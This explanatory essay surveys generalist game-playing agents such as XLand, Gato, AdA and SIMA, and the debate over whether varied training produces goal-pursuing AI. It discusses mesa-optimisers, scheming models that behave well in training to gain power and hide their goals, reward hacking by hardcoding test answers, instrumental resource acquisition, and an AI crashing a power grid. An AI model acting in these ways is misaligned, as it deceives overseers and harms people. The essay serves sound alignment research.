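# What generalist game-playing and multitask agents show about whether varied training produces general goal pursuit

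## What these agents are and how they are trained

A generalist agent is a single neural network that acts in many different settings. It might play dozens of video games or carry out thousands of different errands in simulated worlds. Most earlier game-playing programs were specialists. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go with one learning method, but it had to be retrained from scratch for each game. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) starts from this limitation. Since 2021, DeepMind and other laboratories have trained single networks on hundreds to millions of tasks.

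These systems bear on a dispute over whether training a network to do well at many things turns it into something that pursues goals. Some people see in them the beginnings of general goal pursuit. Others see many separate skills that happen to share one network, and still others see a general ability to carry out whatever goal a user supplies. Judging between these readings requires some vocabulary, most of it from reinforcement learning.

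### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is trial-and-error learning from a score. For example, a simulated robot might start on the first square of a four-square corridor, with a purple sphere on the fourth. The robot's position is the *state*. At each time step the robot takes one of three *actions* (step left, step right or stay put), and the state changes accordingly. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot has observed into its next action. In all the systems below, the policy is a neural network that gives each available action a probability. The *reward* is a number that the training program computes after each time step. In this example, it is 1 if the robot is on the sphere's square and 0 otherwise.

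Training tries to raise the *discounted return*, which adds up the rewards of a whole episode and counts later ones for less:

G = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ, for t = 1 to T

In this formula rₜ is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the episode lasts six steps. A robot that walks straight to the sphere arrives on the third step and earns reward on steps three to six, for a return of 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590 + 0.531, or about 2.51. A robot that waits one step before setting off gets about 1.78. At first the network chooses actions more or less at random. Over many episodes the learning algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) so that actions leading to higher returns become more probable.

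Training uses the reward to update the policy's weights. Some of the systems below also give the policy the reward as an input, and others do not.

The corridor also shows that a high return does not identify the rule an agent has learned. "Walk to the sphere" and "walk right" both earn 2.51 as long as the sphere is always at the right-hand end, so an observer who watches the robot only in this corridor cannot tell which of the two it has learned.

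### Learning from demonstrations

Imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning, dispenses with the score. Someone competent does the task, a recording stores what they observed and what they did, and the network learns to predict each recorded action from what came before it. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the policy as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the history h of observations and actions so far and the task g. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is then

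L = − Σ log π(a | h, g)

with one term for every recorded action. If the network gave the demonstrator's actual move a probability of 0.9, that move adds about 0.11 to the loss. If it gave the move a probability of 0.1, the move adds about 2.30.

This sum does not depend on whether the task was completed. The quality of the result therefore depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations, and, as Zhu observes, the method has no built-in way of improving on them. The network also learns only from situations that the demonstrator got into, so a small mistake of its own can take it into a situation that no recording covers, where another mistake is more likely.

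This matters for the dispute because we would expect a system that steers towards an outcome to recover from a slip, but not one that only copies someone's movements. However, the recordings include human players correcting their own mistakes, and a good enough copy might reproduce those corrections too.

### Many goals and many worlds

A policy for the corridor needs no description of its task, since the task never changes. That changes if we add a yellow cube at the left-hand end, start the robot in the middle, and ask for the sphere in half the episodes and the cube in the rest. A policy that observes only the robot's position can't do well at both. It also needs the goal as an input, written g in Zhu's notation, which makes it a *goal-conditioned policy*. Such a policy can use the same weights to step right from a given square when g is "sphere" and left when g is "cube". The description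 of the goal can be a formula, a sentence, a picture or a demonstration.

*Multitask training* updates one set of weights on a collection of tasks. For reinforcement learning, Zhu states the aim as finding the single policy that earns the most reward on average across environments and tasks. The policy is given the task as an input but must infer what kind of environment it is in from its observations. Because the aim is an average, tasks that come up more often count for more. A network can raise its average by getting better at every task, or by getting very good at common tasks without improving on rare ones. The tasks and their probabilities together are called the *task distribution*.

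Nobody can build millions of tasks by hand, so designers use *procedural generation*, in which they write an algorithm that assembles worlds and tasks from parts. The best-known example in this field is XLand, a simulated 3D playground that Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). An XLand task combines a world (terrain, objects and starting positions), a game (one goal for each player) and the other players' policies. The goals are logical formulas built from relations such as near, on, seeing and holding. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or else to see the opponent. Stooke and colleagues estimate that a world of nine by nine tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts, and that there are more than 10³⁷ distinct two-player games even when each goal has only three alternatives of three conditions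 each.

No network can memorise solutions to that many tasks, and always walking right stops working once the sphere can be anywhere. But variation removes only the shortcuts that depend on the features being varied. Every XLand world has the same controls and physics, and its movable objects come in three colours and four shapes, so a policy can rely on any of these without losing reward.

Experimenters keep some tasks, called *held-out tasks*, out of training and use them only to test whether a network has learned more than its training tasks. In a *zero-shot* test, the network attempts a held-out task with no further training or practice on it.

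How much a held-out test can show depends on what the experimenters held out. In their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a new map usually keeps a game's rules and controls, whereas a new mode of the same game can change the rewards, the opponents or the rules. Holding out an entire game is a broader test. Even then, an agent may succeed through navigation and object-handling skills that many games share, in which case its success is little evidence that it can reason under unfamiliar rules.

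Luo and colleagues also distinguish reusing a learning method from reusing a trained network. DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, runs with one configuration on more than 150 tasks, but it trains a separate network for each. This shows that the algorithm works on many tasks, but not how many tasks any one network can do. The dispute about goal pursuit concerns systems in which one network does all the tasks.

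### The main systems

The **XLand agents** of July 2021 were trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that a generator kept adjusting so that they were neither too easy nor too hard. The reward was 1 at each time step when the agent's goal was true and 0 otherwise. The policy received as input a first-person image, a signal of whether it was holding something, and its own goal, but not the other players' goals or the reward.

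**Gato** followed in 2022 (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, *A Generalist Agent*). It is a single network of about 1.2 billion weights, trained purely by imitation on 604 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and a real robot arm, along with text and captioned images. For the simulated tasks, the demonstrators were specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning. Gato converts image patches, joint angles, button presses and words into one long sequence of tokens, and its loss is the imitation loss above, counted only over the text and the actions. Because many tasks give the network similar observations, Reed and colleagues prompt it with part of a successful demonstration to identify the task. For some training sequences, they took the prompt from the end of an episode to show the network the outcome to reach.

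DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team described **AdA** (Adaptive Agent) in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The team trained it by reinforcement learning in an extended version of XLand with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The extension adds rules for how objects react with each other. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. Some or all of these rules can be hidden from the agent. AdA gets several attempts at a task and keeps its memory between attempts. Unlike the 2021 XLand agents, it also receives its latest reward as an input.

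In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) trained **SIMA** (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) to imitate human players in commercial games, such as No Man's Sky and Valheim, and in several research worlds. SIMA receives the screen image and an instruction in ordinary English, and outputs keyboard and mouse actions. It has no access to a game's score, and most of its instructions take a player about ten seconds or less to carry out.

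Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024) describes two ways the recordings were made. In some sessions, one player told another what to do. In others, people played freely, then watched themselves and wrote instructions that would have led to what they had done. The "goal" in this second kind of training data is a label added afterwards, and it may not match what the player was trying to do at the time.

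Google DeepMind announced **SIMA 2** in November 2025. The agent starts from a language model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. According to the technical report, *SIMA 2* (2025), the team first trained this model on recorded human play, mixed with a smaller set of examples to which a larger Gemini model had added written reasoning and dialogue. They then applied reinforcement learning on tasks whose completion a program could check. The report distinguishes between tests in familiar games, with starting points absent from the training data, and tests in games the agent never trained on.

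| System | Date | Kind of world | Training signal | Form of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLand agents | 2021 | Generated 3D arenas with other players | Reward; later generations also learn from earlier ones | Logical formula |
| Gato | 2022 | Atari, simulated control tasks, a real robot arm; also text and images | Imitation, mostly of specialist agents | Prompt, usually a demonstration |
| AdA | 2023 | Generated 3D arenas with partly hidden rules | Reward, with a teacher network early on | Logical formula |
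| SIMA | 2024 | Commercial games and research worlds | Imitation of human players | Instruction in English |
| SIMA 2 | 2025 | Commercial games and research worlds | Imitation, then reward | Instruction in words or images |

*NitroGen* (2026) applies behaviour cloning to 40,000 hours of public gameplay video from more than 1,000 games. Its policy takes no language instruction, so users cannot redirect it by changing what they ask for. Luo and colleagues describe ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which general-purpose language models play unfamiliar games without instructions and must infer both the rules and the goal.

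### Three questions about such an agent

People who argue about generalist agents often conflate three questions. The first is whether an agent's competence is general, meaning that it extends to many tasks, including new ones. The second is whether its behaviour is *goal pursuit*, meaning that it keeps steering towards an outcome and changes its methods when circumstances change. The third is whose goal it is. A *supplied goal* is given to the agent as an input, and the agent drops it when the input changes. An agent's *own goal* is an outcome that it keeps steering towards regardless of its instructions. Three familiar cases show that answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily settle the others.

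A thermostat has a very narrow competence. It can hold a room at 20 degrees through a cold night, which looks a little like goal pursuit, but it can only switch the heating on or off. If a lamp warms the sensor, the thermostat leaves the heating off while the room goes cold. Its goal, if it has one, is the temperature set on the dial.

A chess program is also narrow, since it can do nothing away from the board. But on the board it pursues a goal about as clearly as anything does. If one route to checkmate is blocked, it looks for another, even in positions and against opponents that nobody prepared it for. No input will make an ordinary chess program try to lose, so by the definition above, winning is its own goal. This holds even though programmers put the goal there, because the definition depends only on whether an instruction can displace the goal.

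A courier has many skills and will get a parcel across town despite a closed road, a flat tyre or a wrong house number. The delivery address is a supplied goal, so the courier turns round if the dispatcher changes it. Couriers also have goals of their own, such as getting paid and being home by six, which stay the same when the address changes. These goals are normally hidden because delivering the parcel serves them. They would show if the dispatcher sent a distant address at ten to six, when making the delivery would mean getting home late.

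These questions need different experiments. Held-out tasks test for generality. A test for goal pursuit has to block the agent's usual route or undo its progress, then see whether it finds another way. To learn whose goal it is, an experimenter has to change or remove the instruction and see what the agent keeps doing. Abi Raad and colleagues included a simple version of this last test in SIMA's evaluation. They gave the agent one goal, interrupted with another, and checked whether it switched. The courier would also pass that test. Switching on command is evidence that the agent's current goal was supplied to it, but doesn't rule out another, underlying goal.

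## The case that varied training produces general goal pursuit

People who expect varied training to produce goal pursuit usually start from what a network would need in order to do well at a great many tasks. Their argument has four premises:

1. A network of limited size cannot store a separate routine for every task.
2. One procedure that represents a goal and searches for ways to reach it can cover many tasks cheaply.
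3. Training finds such a procedure when the tasks are varied enough.
4. Larger training runs use more varied tasks.

If all four claims are true, larger runs should tend to produce networks that represent goals and search for ways to reach them. Mathematics can partly settle whether search is an efficient way to cover many tasks. The rest is empirical, since it depends on how big networks are, what training produces and what developers choose to build.

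### Limited capacity

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent in a rich environment has to learn as it goes, because its capacity is too limited to hold detailed knowledge of every situation in advance. For example, an early human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, face polar bears or lions, build with ice or mud, hunt or farm, and live through locusts or war. The need to learn doesn't imply general goal pursuit, because an agent could pick up local habits from experience without representing any goal.

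Systems differ enormously in how much network capacity they have per task. DeepMind reports that each of the final XLand agents trained on about 3.4 million tasks. A reader estimated online that the network had about 3.5 million weights, or roughly one per task. Gato has around two million weights per task. It therefore looks impossible for an XLand agent to store a separate routine for every task, but quite feasible for Gato.

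These ratios are crude because XLand tasks have so much in common that a routine for walking up to a purple sphere is useful in a huge number of them. The relevant number is how many tasks need really different behaviour, which is much harder to count. Networks also keep getting bigger, so the premise stays true only if the variety of tasks grows faster than the networks do.

### Search as a compact solution

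*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed version of the argument. It defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because although its designer searched for a design that keeps water in a bottle, the cap itself runs no search. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, the paper calls the network a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective the *mesa-objective*.

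This definition concerns a network's internal structure, whereas the earlier definition of goal pursuit concerns behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search is enough to give a system coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

Hubinger and colleagues use a maze to explain why search is compact. Writing out the route through a maze with 1,000 two-way junctions takes 1,000 bits, and the routes through 10,000 such mazes take ten million. A program that can find a path through any maze is short, and stays the same length however many mazes there are. If training favours compact solutions, it may therefore produce the path-finding program. Hubinger and colleagues think this could happen even with a single maze, if the maze is complicated enough and the pressure towards compactness is strong enough. That pressure could come from the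 network's limited size, explicit penalties during training, or the tendency of neural networks to fit simple functions even without a penalty.

Mazes are a favourable case because one short algorithm solves them all. At the other extreme, Hubinger and colleagues point out that a few fixed rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and that a network learning to label random noise would have nothing to compress. Chess and Go are closer to mazes, because searching ahead through possible moves, guided by learned judgements about positions, works across a vast number of board states. However, programmers wrote the search procedure into AlphaZero, so while its success shows that search is a good way to cover many situations, it doesn't show that training would discover search unaided.

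### Whether training would find it

To argue that varied tasks push training towards search, Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model. Suppose an environment contains N situations, each of which needs completely different behaviour. The model measures optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x bits of searching for itself whenever it acts. The remainder goes into tuning the network's ready-made responses, and has to be shared among all N situations. Each situation therefore gets a total of

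(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest. As N grows, the tuning is spread more thinly. The search term doesn't shrink, because the network can devote all of its search to the situation it is in.

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. Taking P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², purely as an illustration, gives these results:

| Situations (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total without search |
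|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With two situations, search adds almost nothing. With 1,000, the network does best by relying on it entirely.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs completely different behaviour. If 1,000 tasks call for only 20 skills, N is closer to 20, and with the same numbers search raises the total from 500 to just 505. People who expect varied training to produce a collection of separate skills make roughly this objection. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and they acknowledge that N is vague because an environment can be divided into situations at several levels of detail.

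The model also assumes that training can reach the best value of x. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a network's weights in small steps, and each step generally has to improve performance. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a search algorithm might not help until much of it is in place, in which case training might never assemble it. A penalty on computing time would also favour ready-made responses over search, while memory would favour search because the network could carry intermediate results from one step to the next. In 2019 they expected learned optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and they deliberately offered theoretical considerations instead of examples.

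In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) predict more firmly that networks will come to plan towards *internally-represented goals* much more extensively. They say a policy does this if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They take no firm position on how far existing networks do this, though they cite small experiments in which networks without a built-in planner seem to have learned to plan or to predict the results of their actions. They expect developers to build networks capable of such planning, and training to bring it out, because planning is often an efficient way to use limited data and people rely on it in tasks where early choices matter much later.

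In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) expects any AI that matches humans across diverse tasks to need a reusable ability to reason about means, similar to the one that usually lets people work out how to do an unfamiliar task. He considers this one of the strongest arguments for expecting flexible goal pursuit instead of brittle rules. But the need to act quickly and well within a limited range of situations favours rules of thumb. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, even if the same instincts would fail in cryptocurrency. Carlsmith therefore thinks that even somewhat superhuman systems will plausibly still combine flexible goal pursuit with rules of thumb.

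In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith assumes that the systems he discusses are goal-directed, and says that this assumption is not innocuous. He does not predict that training will produce such systems. His estimate of about 25% that a model will perform well in training partly as a strategy for gaining power applies only to models that are already coherently goal-directed and understand that they are in training.

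### Reward in a rich environment

Silver and colleagues offer a different explanation of general ability, hypothesising that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, to minimise its hunger, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about where they are. In a world as complicated as ours, maximising even a simple reward, such as 1 for each round pebble collected, could require understanding tides, persuading people to help or setting up a pebble-collecting company.

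"Reward is Enough" also conjectures that powerful agents that learn by trial and error to maximise reward will develop general intelligence in practice if their environment is rich enough. It gives no guarantee about how much experience this would take.

In this account, the variety comes from one complicated world rather than a long list of tasks. An animal that eats fruit might find a new tree every day, then get injured, then live through a drought. An agent that could respond to all this, or a pebble-collecting agent that set up a company when the beach ran out of pebbles, would count as pursuing a goal by its behaviour. But Silver and colleagues make no claim about how such an agent represents its goal internally. The "goal" in their examples is the reward signal, and an agent that is very good at collecting pebbles might represent its goal as pebbles, or reward, or neither. One reply,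 *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022), disputes that a single-number reward is enough for a system that is also aligned with human interests.

Silver and Richard Sutton, another of the four authors, returned to learning from interaction in a 2025 paper, "Welcome to the Era of Experience". Amii, a Canadian AI institute, summarises the paper in *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) as describing a shift from systems that learn solely from human data to systems that learn through their own interactions and observations. If Silver and Sutton are right, future training will include many situations that no designer thought of, which supports the premise that larger runs will be more varied.

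Commercial incentives also favour general goal pursuit. Carlsmith expects developers to want systems that can work towards distant targets, such as making money for a company over the next year. But Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could instead build many narrow systems that together offer the same services, since restricting each system's tasks might make learned optimisers less likely.

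### From searching for means to having a goal

Even if all four premises are true, they fit a network that searches for ways to do whatever its instructions specify just as well as a network with a fixed goal of its own. In XLand, the goal changes from task to task, so a network that ignored its goal input would lose a lot of reward. Showing that a network that pursues goals generally also has goals of its own would take further argument.

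Hubinger and colleagues point out that programmers choose the reward but not the mesa-objective, the goal that a trained system itself optimises for. Any objective that leads to good behaviour on the training tasks could therefore survive. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might head for the doors or for the red objects. The example does not settle whether an instruction could displace the learned goal.

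Ngo and colleagues argue that learned goals could also be much broader than the training that produced them. OpenAI trained its language model InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, but it also followed instructions in French. They suggest that the model had learned a general representation of obedience, and that "follow instructions" may be simpler for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English". Under the definitions used here, though, this is broad competence at supplied goals.

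Ngo and colleagues argue that a system could learn unwanted goals if pursuing them is consistently correlated with reward. Training on a wider range of tasks breaks many accidental correlations, but some could survive. For instance, many real-world tasks require resources, so varied training might keep reinforcing the acquisition of resources until it became a goal in itself. If this is right, variety would remove goals that help with only a few tasks and strengthen those that help with nearly all of them. Ngo and colleagues expect sufficiently advanced systems to end up with some broad goals that conflict with what people want.

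Carlsmith asks whether a model's goals might extend beyond the *episode*, the period over which training directly pressures the model to care about results. An agent rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. During training, this goal might produce the same behaviour as wanting coins only within the ten minutes, especially if the agent rarely has a chance to give up coins now for more coins later. He suggests that goals may not have time limits by default.

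Training might also discourage longer-term goals. A model with five minutes to solve a maths problem would score badly if it spent them writing a letter urging future mathematicians to solve it. Trainers could set up such trade-offs on purpose and train the longer-term goal away, at least until the model understood the training process well enough to hide that goal. Carlsmith does not claim to know which effect would be stronger.

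### How safety researchers read the XLand result

In its July 2021 announcement, DeepMind reported that the XLand agents, when faced with an unfamiliar task, often experimented and rearranged things until they reached a rewarding state. It also cautioned that the agents' intentions were hard to determine and that much of this behaviour looked accidental.

Some readers on AI safety forums treated the result as an early demonstration of general goal pursuit. One argued that the XLand agents were both general and goal-directed, if only very weakly, whereas the language model GPT-3 was only general and the Go program AlphaGo was only goal-directed. This reader compared the agents to GPT-1, a much weaker forerunner of GPT-3, and guessed that two more papers and a few more factors of ten in computing power would produce an agent equivalent of GPT-3. Another reader took the result as support for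 *Reward is enough*, a paper published two months earlier.

One skeptic objected that generality should be judged by how much is new in each task, and that agents had met XLand's unchanging physics an enormous number of times in training. The reply was that humans also evolved under a single set of physical laws. That is a fair point about physics, but it doesn't address how different the games themselves were.

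One commenter welcomed the agents' taking a description of their goal as an input, seeing this as a step towards AI that follows instructions. But the commenter suspected that the agents used the description only as information about how to get reward, and so would not be *corrigible*, meaning willing to accept correction. The training tasks could not settle this. An XLand agent earned reward exactly when its supplied goal was true, so an agent pursuing reward would have behaved identically to one carrying out its instructions.

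## The case for separate skills and the case for supplied goals

People who reject the case for general goal pursuit give two different reasons. Some doubt that varied training produces a network that searches for ways to reach goals. They expect it to produce many local routines and some way of choosing among them, which would look like goal pursuit only on tasks close to the training tasks. Others grant that an agent may be very good at reaching goals, even unfamiliar ones, but they point out that the goal is an input and deny that anything in the agent wants anything once that input is removed.

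An agent that mastered completely unfamiliar games would count against the separate-skills view but not against the supplied-goals view.

### A stock of routines

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a machine made of a huge number of if-then rules. For example, if the machine is in the hallway, it might move north, and if it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs, it might raise them to its waist. Grace expects someone could design such a machine to tidy a house reliably, even though it never compares plans. But it wouldn't find strange new ways to tidy the house, and nobody should count on it to work in unfamiliar circumstances.

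Grace calls this a *weak pseudo-agent*. For Grace, a full agent always takes the action that scores best under one fixed way of valuing outcomes. Always finding that action is computationally intractable, so every real system is a pseudo-agent to some degree. An ordinary thermostat is at the weak end of the spectrum, followed by one that also controls the windows. Near the strong end is a thermostat that keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

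Some people expect systems to move along this spectrum by themselves, because an inconsistent system has reason to fix its inconsistencies. Grace replies that a repair can leave the system as inconsistent as before. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears but pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and lowers their value to that of pears. It now prefers bananas to pears, pears to apples and apples to bananas, so its preferences are still circular. Grace thinks such failures are probably rarer than successful repairs, but isn't sure. In 2022, Grace guessed that machine learning was producing something closer to the reflex machine, but added that the systems of the time weren't the concern.

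Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, explains how reward could build routines of this kind. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. One of the simplest, REINFORCE, changes the weights after each action in proportion to

(G − b) × ∇ log π(a | h, g)

Here G is the return that followed, b is the algorithm's estimate of that return, and ∇ log π(a | h, g) is the direction to move the weights to make the chosen action more probable. In the four-square corridor, if b is 2.1, walking straight to the sphere gets a multiplier of +0.41, and waiting a step first gets −0.32. The same log-probability appears in the imitation loss. As Belrose and Pope (2024) point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, REINFORCE amounts to a generalised form of imitation learning, in which the network also learns to avoid copying episodes that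 went worse than expected.

Reward enters this formula only as a multiplier, so the network doesn't need to observe or represent it. Turner gives the example of an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The network is probably processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so pressing the button strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish near the centre of view, grab it". Turner sees no more reason to expect the network to learn to care about the button than to care about blue walls if the room happens to be blue.

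This supports the separate-skills view only up to a point. Turner expects the rubbish-handling computations to become active in many situations and to steer towards a future in which the rubbish is in the bin. An intelligent agent of this kind might decline to press its own reward button, because it could foresee that the reward would train it to care about something else. Turner disagrees with people who think the agent's goal would be reward.

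Turner acknowledges that broad training makes the argument less secure. If an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, each task strengthens its own routines only in that task's context, but both tasks could strengthen reasoning about what will be rewarded, because it would help with both. Turner answers that this training selects equally hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. Critics add that a policy-gradient algorithm can train a network that runs a second learning algorithm in its memory, and that this inner algorithm may well pursue reward. AdA has the inputs such an algorithm would need, since it receives its latest reward and keeps its memory between attempts.

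Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, has since defended the essay against evidence that language models "reward hack", for example by hardcoding the answers to coding tests. Turner counts these as unintended solutions to a task, and says the original claim is only about systems that try to maximise the reward function for its own sake. This narrows the claim. A model that looked for ways to pass the tests on every kind of task would be pursuing a quite general goal, even if it was not trying to maximise the reward function itself.

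### Goals as descriptions of behaviour

Belrose and Pope doubt that an AI system has a true underlying goal. In their view, which they call *goal reductionism*, a network learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and people may then find it convenient to summarise its behaviour by naming a goal. In the opposing view, which they call *goal realism*, the goal comes first and explains the behaviour.

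One of their arguments is that specialising is more efficient than staying flexible. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a system able to take on any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current goal, in case it is useful for another. It also has to give up shortcuts that work for only some goals. This is a good argument about a network with one job, but a weaker one about XLand, where a network that specialised in one goal would lose reward on the others. Varied goals make flexibility worthwhile, but training rewards only as much of it as those goals require.

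Belrose and Pope also argue that a network could search for high-scoring plans without pursuing a goal in any worrying sense. They imagine a hospital planning system that asks a language model for N operation plans, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This system fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, but its behaviour depends as much on what the language model tends to propose as on the classifier. If N is enormous, the system will find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Belrose and Pope don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because that plan isn't the best match for the simple features a classifier learns from past lawsuits.

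The example is convincing for that classifier. It is less convincing for a system that scores plans by predicting their consequences with a good model of the hospital, because that system could predict that cancelled operations don't lead to lawsuits.

The "counting argument" in their title is a different one, which Carlsmith discusses in connection with scheming (behaving well in training as a strategy for gaining power). A very wide range of goals could motivate a schemer, whereas a model that behaves well for other reasons needs fairly specific goals. In this sense there are more possible schemers, so training might seem likely to produce one.

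Belrose and Pope respond with a parody. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples and generalises to new sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, so a rule that gets all 992 right could give any answers at all to the other 99,999,008. Almost every rule that fits the examples is therefore useless on new sums, and by the same reasoning training should have produced a useless one. Networks can represent such useless rules, as Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed by deliberately training networks that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data.

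Steven Byrnes replied in the essay's comments that a sensible count gives more weight to simpler rules, and that this explains why networks learn addition. He argued that such a count can still favour unwanted goals, because leaving a goal to chance takes less information than specifying that it must be helpfulness. Another commenter doubted that counting added anything to the argument once simplicity was included, and mentioned the video game CoinRun, where moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough for a policy to learn to collect it rather than just run right.

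Byrnes assumed a powerful AI that could already plan and deceive. His reply is therefore about which goal such a system would have, and it gives those who argue for separate skills no reason to expect varied training to produce planning.

Soon after the essay appeared, critics of Grace gave that camp a more direct reply, based on the difficulty of some tasks. Reflexes might be enough to tidy a house, but no one can currently cure every disease, so a system that could reliably do it would almost by definition have to find new methods. Others add that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan in advance, so the system would also have to keep changing its plan as it went.

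This is persuasive for very hard objectives, but most of SIMA's instructions take about ten seconds to carry out, which a practised routine can easily cover. A new route can also consist of old routines in a new order. If the agent chooses that order by predicting where each routine will lead, it differs little from a planner.

### Competence as a service

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects AI to become able to do almost any task, but as a collection of services. Sotala (2020) describes a service as a system that performs some task with limits on its results, resources and time. Translating a text superbly, for example, might take detailed knowledge of engineering and history, but the job ends when the text is translated. Reinforcement-learning agents that act in episodes, including the XLand agents, also count as services.

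Part of the case is about engineering. Drexler expected broad ability to come from combining narrower components. A system that learned only from roads, for example, would seldom see a child chase a ball, which is common on playgrounds. He also thought it implausible that reinforcement learning on a single system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. This part of the case looks weaker now that Gato and large language models each combine a wide range of abilities in a single network.

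The argument about goals doesn't depend on the number of networks. Drexler considers agents that learn human-like tasks through curiosity, imitation and imagined outcomes, and argues that even an unlimited range of bounded tasks would not directly give them anything like a person's life goals. People may expect otherwise because evolution gave all the intelligent creatures they know abilities and drives together.

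Drexler also argues that optimising a system harder can make it narrower, just as a car built for racing can't carry a load of passengers. If training penalises compute use and side effects, stronger optimisation should remove any planning that doesn't help with the task. Acquiring resources or protecting itself may help a system with almost any long-term goal, but it doesn't help to translate a sentence. Grace similarly argues that someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them has no reason to spend the game gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing.

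Ngo and colleagues expect nearly the opposite, since they think varied training might reinforce acquiring resources until it became a goal in itself. Both could be right about different training runs. Drexler's prediction would be more likely to hold for short tasks that penalise wasted effort, and theirs for long tasks in which early gains help later.

Like Turner, Drexler distinguishes reward from what an agent values. When DeepMind trained agents on many Atari games, it had to keep adjusting the scores so that each game gave a useful training signal. It could not just scale the scores and add them up as if they measured the same thing.

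Drexler's essay *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, describes the default behavior of current systems as *responsive agency*, meaning that they apply their abilities when someone gives them a task or a role. On this account, training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play. The philosopher Boudry writes in *What Does AI Want?* that if nobody asks these systems anything, they will just sit there for ever.

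A chatbot does nothing between questions, mainly because no program is running its network then. A game-playing agent's program runs the network at every time step, so an XLand agent with a blank goal would still produce actions. The question is whether those actions would steer towards anything, and a chatbot's inactivity is not evidence either way.

### One change away from a fixed goal

Critics of the supplied-goals view reply that it grants them the hard part. Carlsmith describes a "clean" form of goal-directedness in which a system divides into a *goal slot* and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. The engine contains the system's knowledge and its ability to reason about means. Anyone who changes the contents of the slot redirects the whole engine without having to alter it. A general solver of this kind is therefore one change away from having a fixed goal. Take a goal-conditioned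 policy π(a | h, g) and set g permanently to some particular goal, g*:

π*(a | h) = π(a | h, g*)

A programmer could fix the original policy's goal input to a single goal, g*, with one line of code. The new policy would have no goal input for a user to change. If the original policy pursued supplied goals well, the new one will keep pursuing g* whatever anyone tells it, which makes g* its own goal.

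People who hold the supplied-goals view can accept this, because they are describing what training produces by default, and somebody still has to write the line of code. *The Resource Frame* allows for *contingent agency*, meaning goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour that results from particular conditions and design choices. The possible causes it lists include reinforcement learning in interactive environments and training on human behaviour. Drexler thinks developers and governments can address such causes, but that a drive inherent in intelligence would be much harder to counter. This is a large concession for generalist agents, because laboratories train most of them through reinforcement learning in interactive environments and imitation of human players.

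A supplied goal can also be dangerous even if it stays the same. Drexler's own example is a reinforcement-learning system with full access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. The system might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid.

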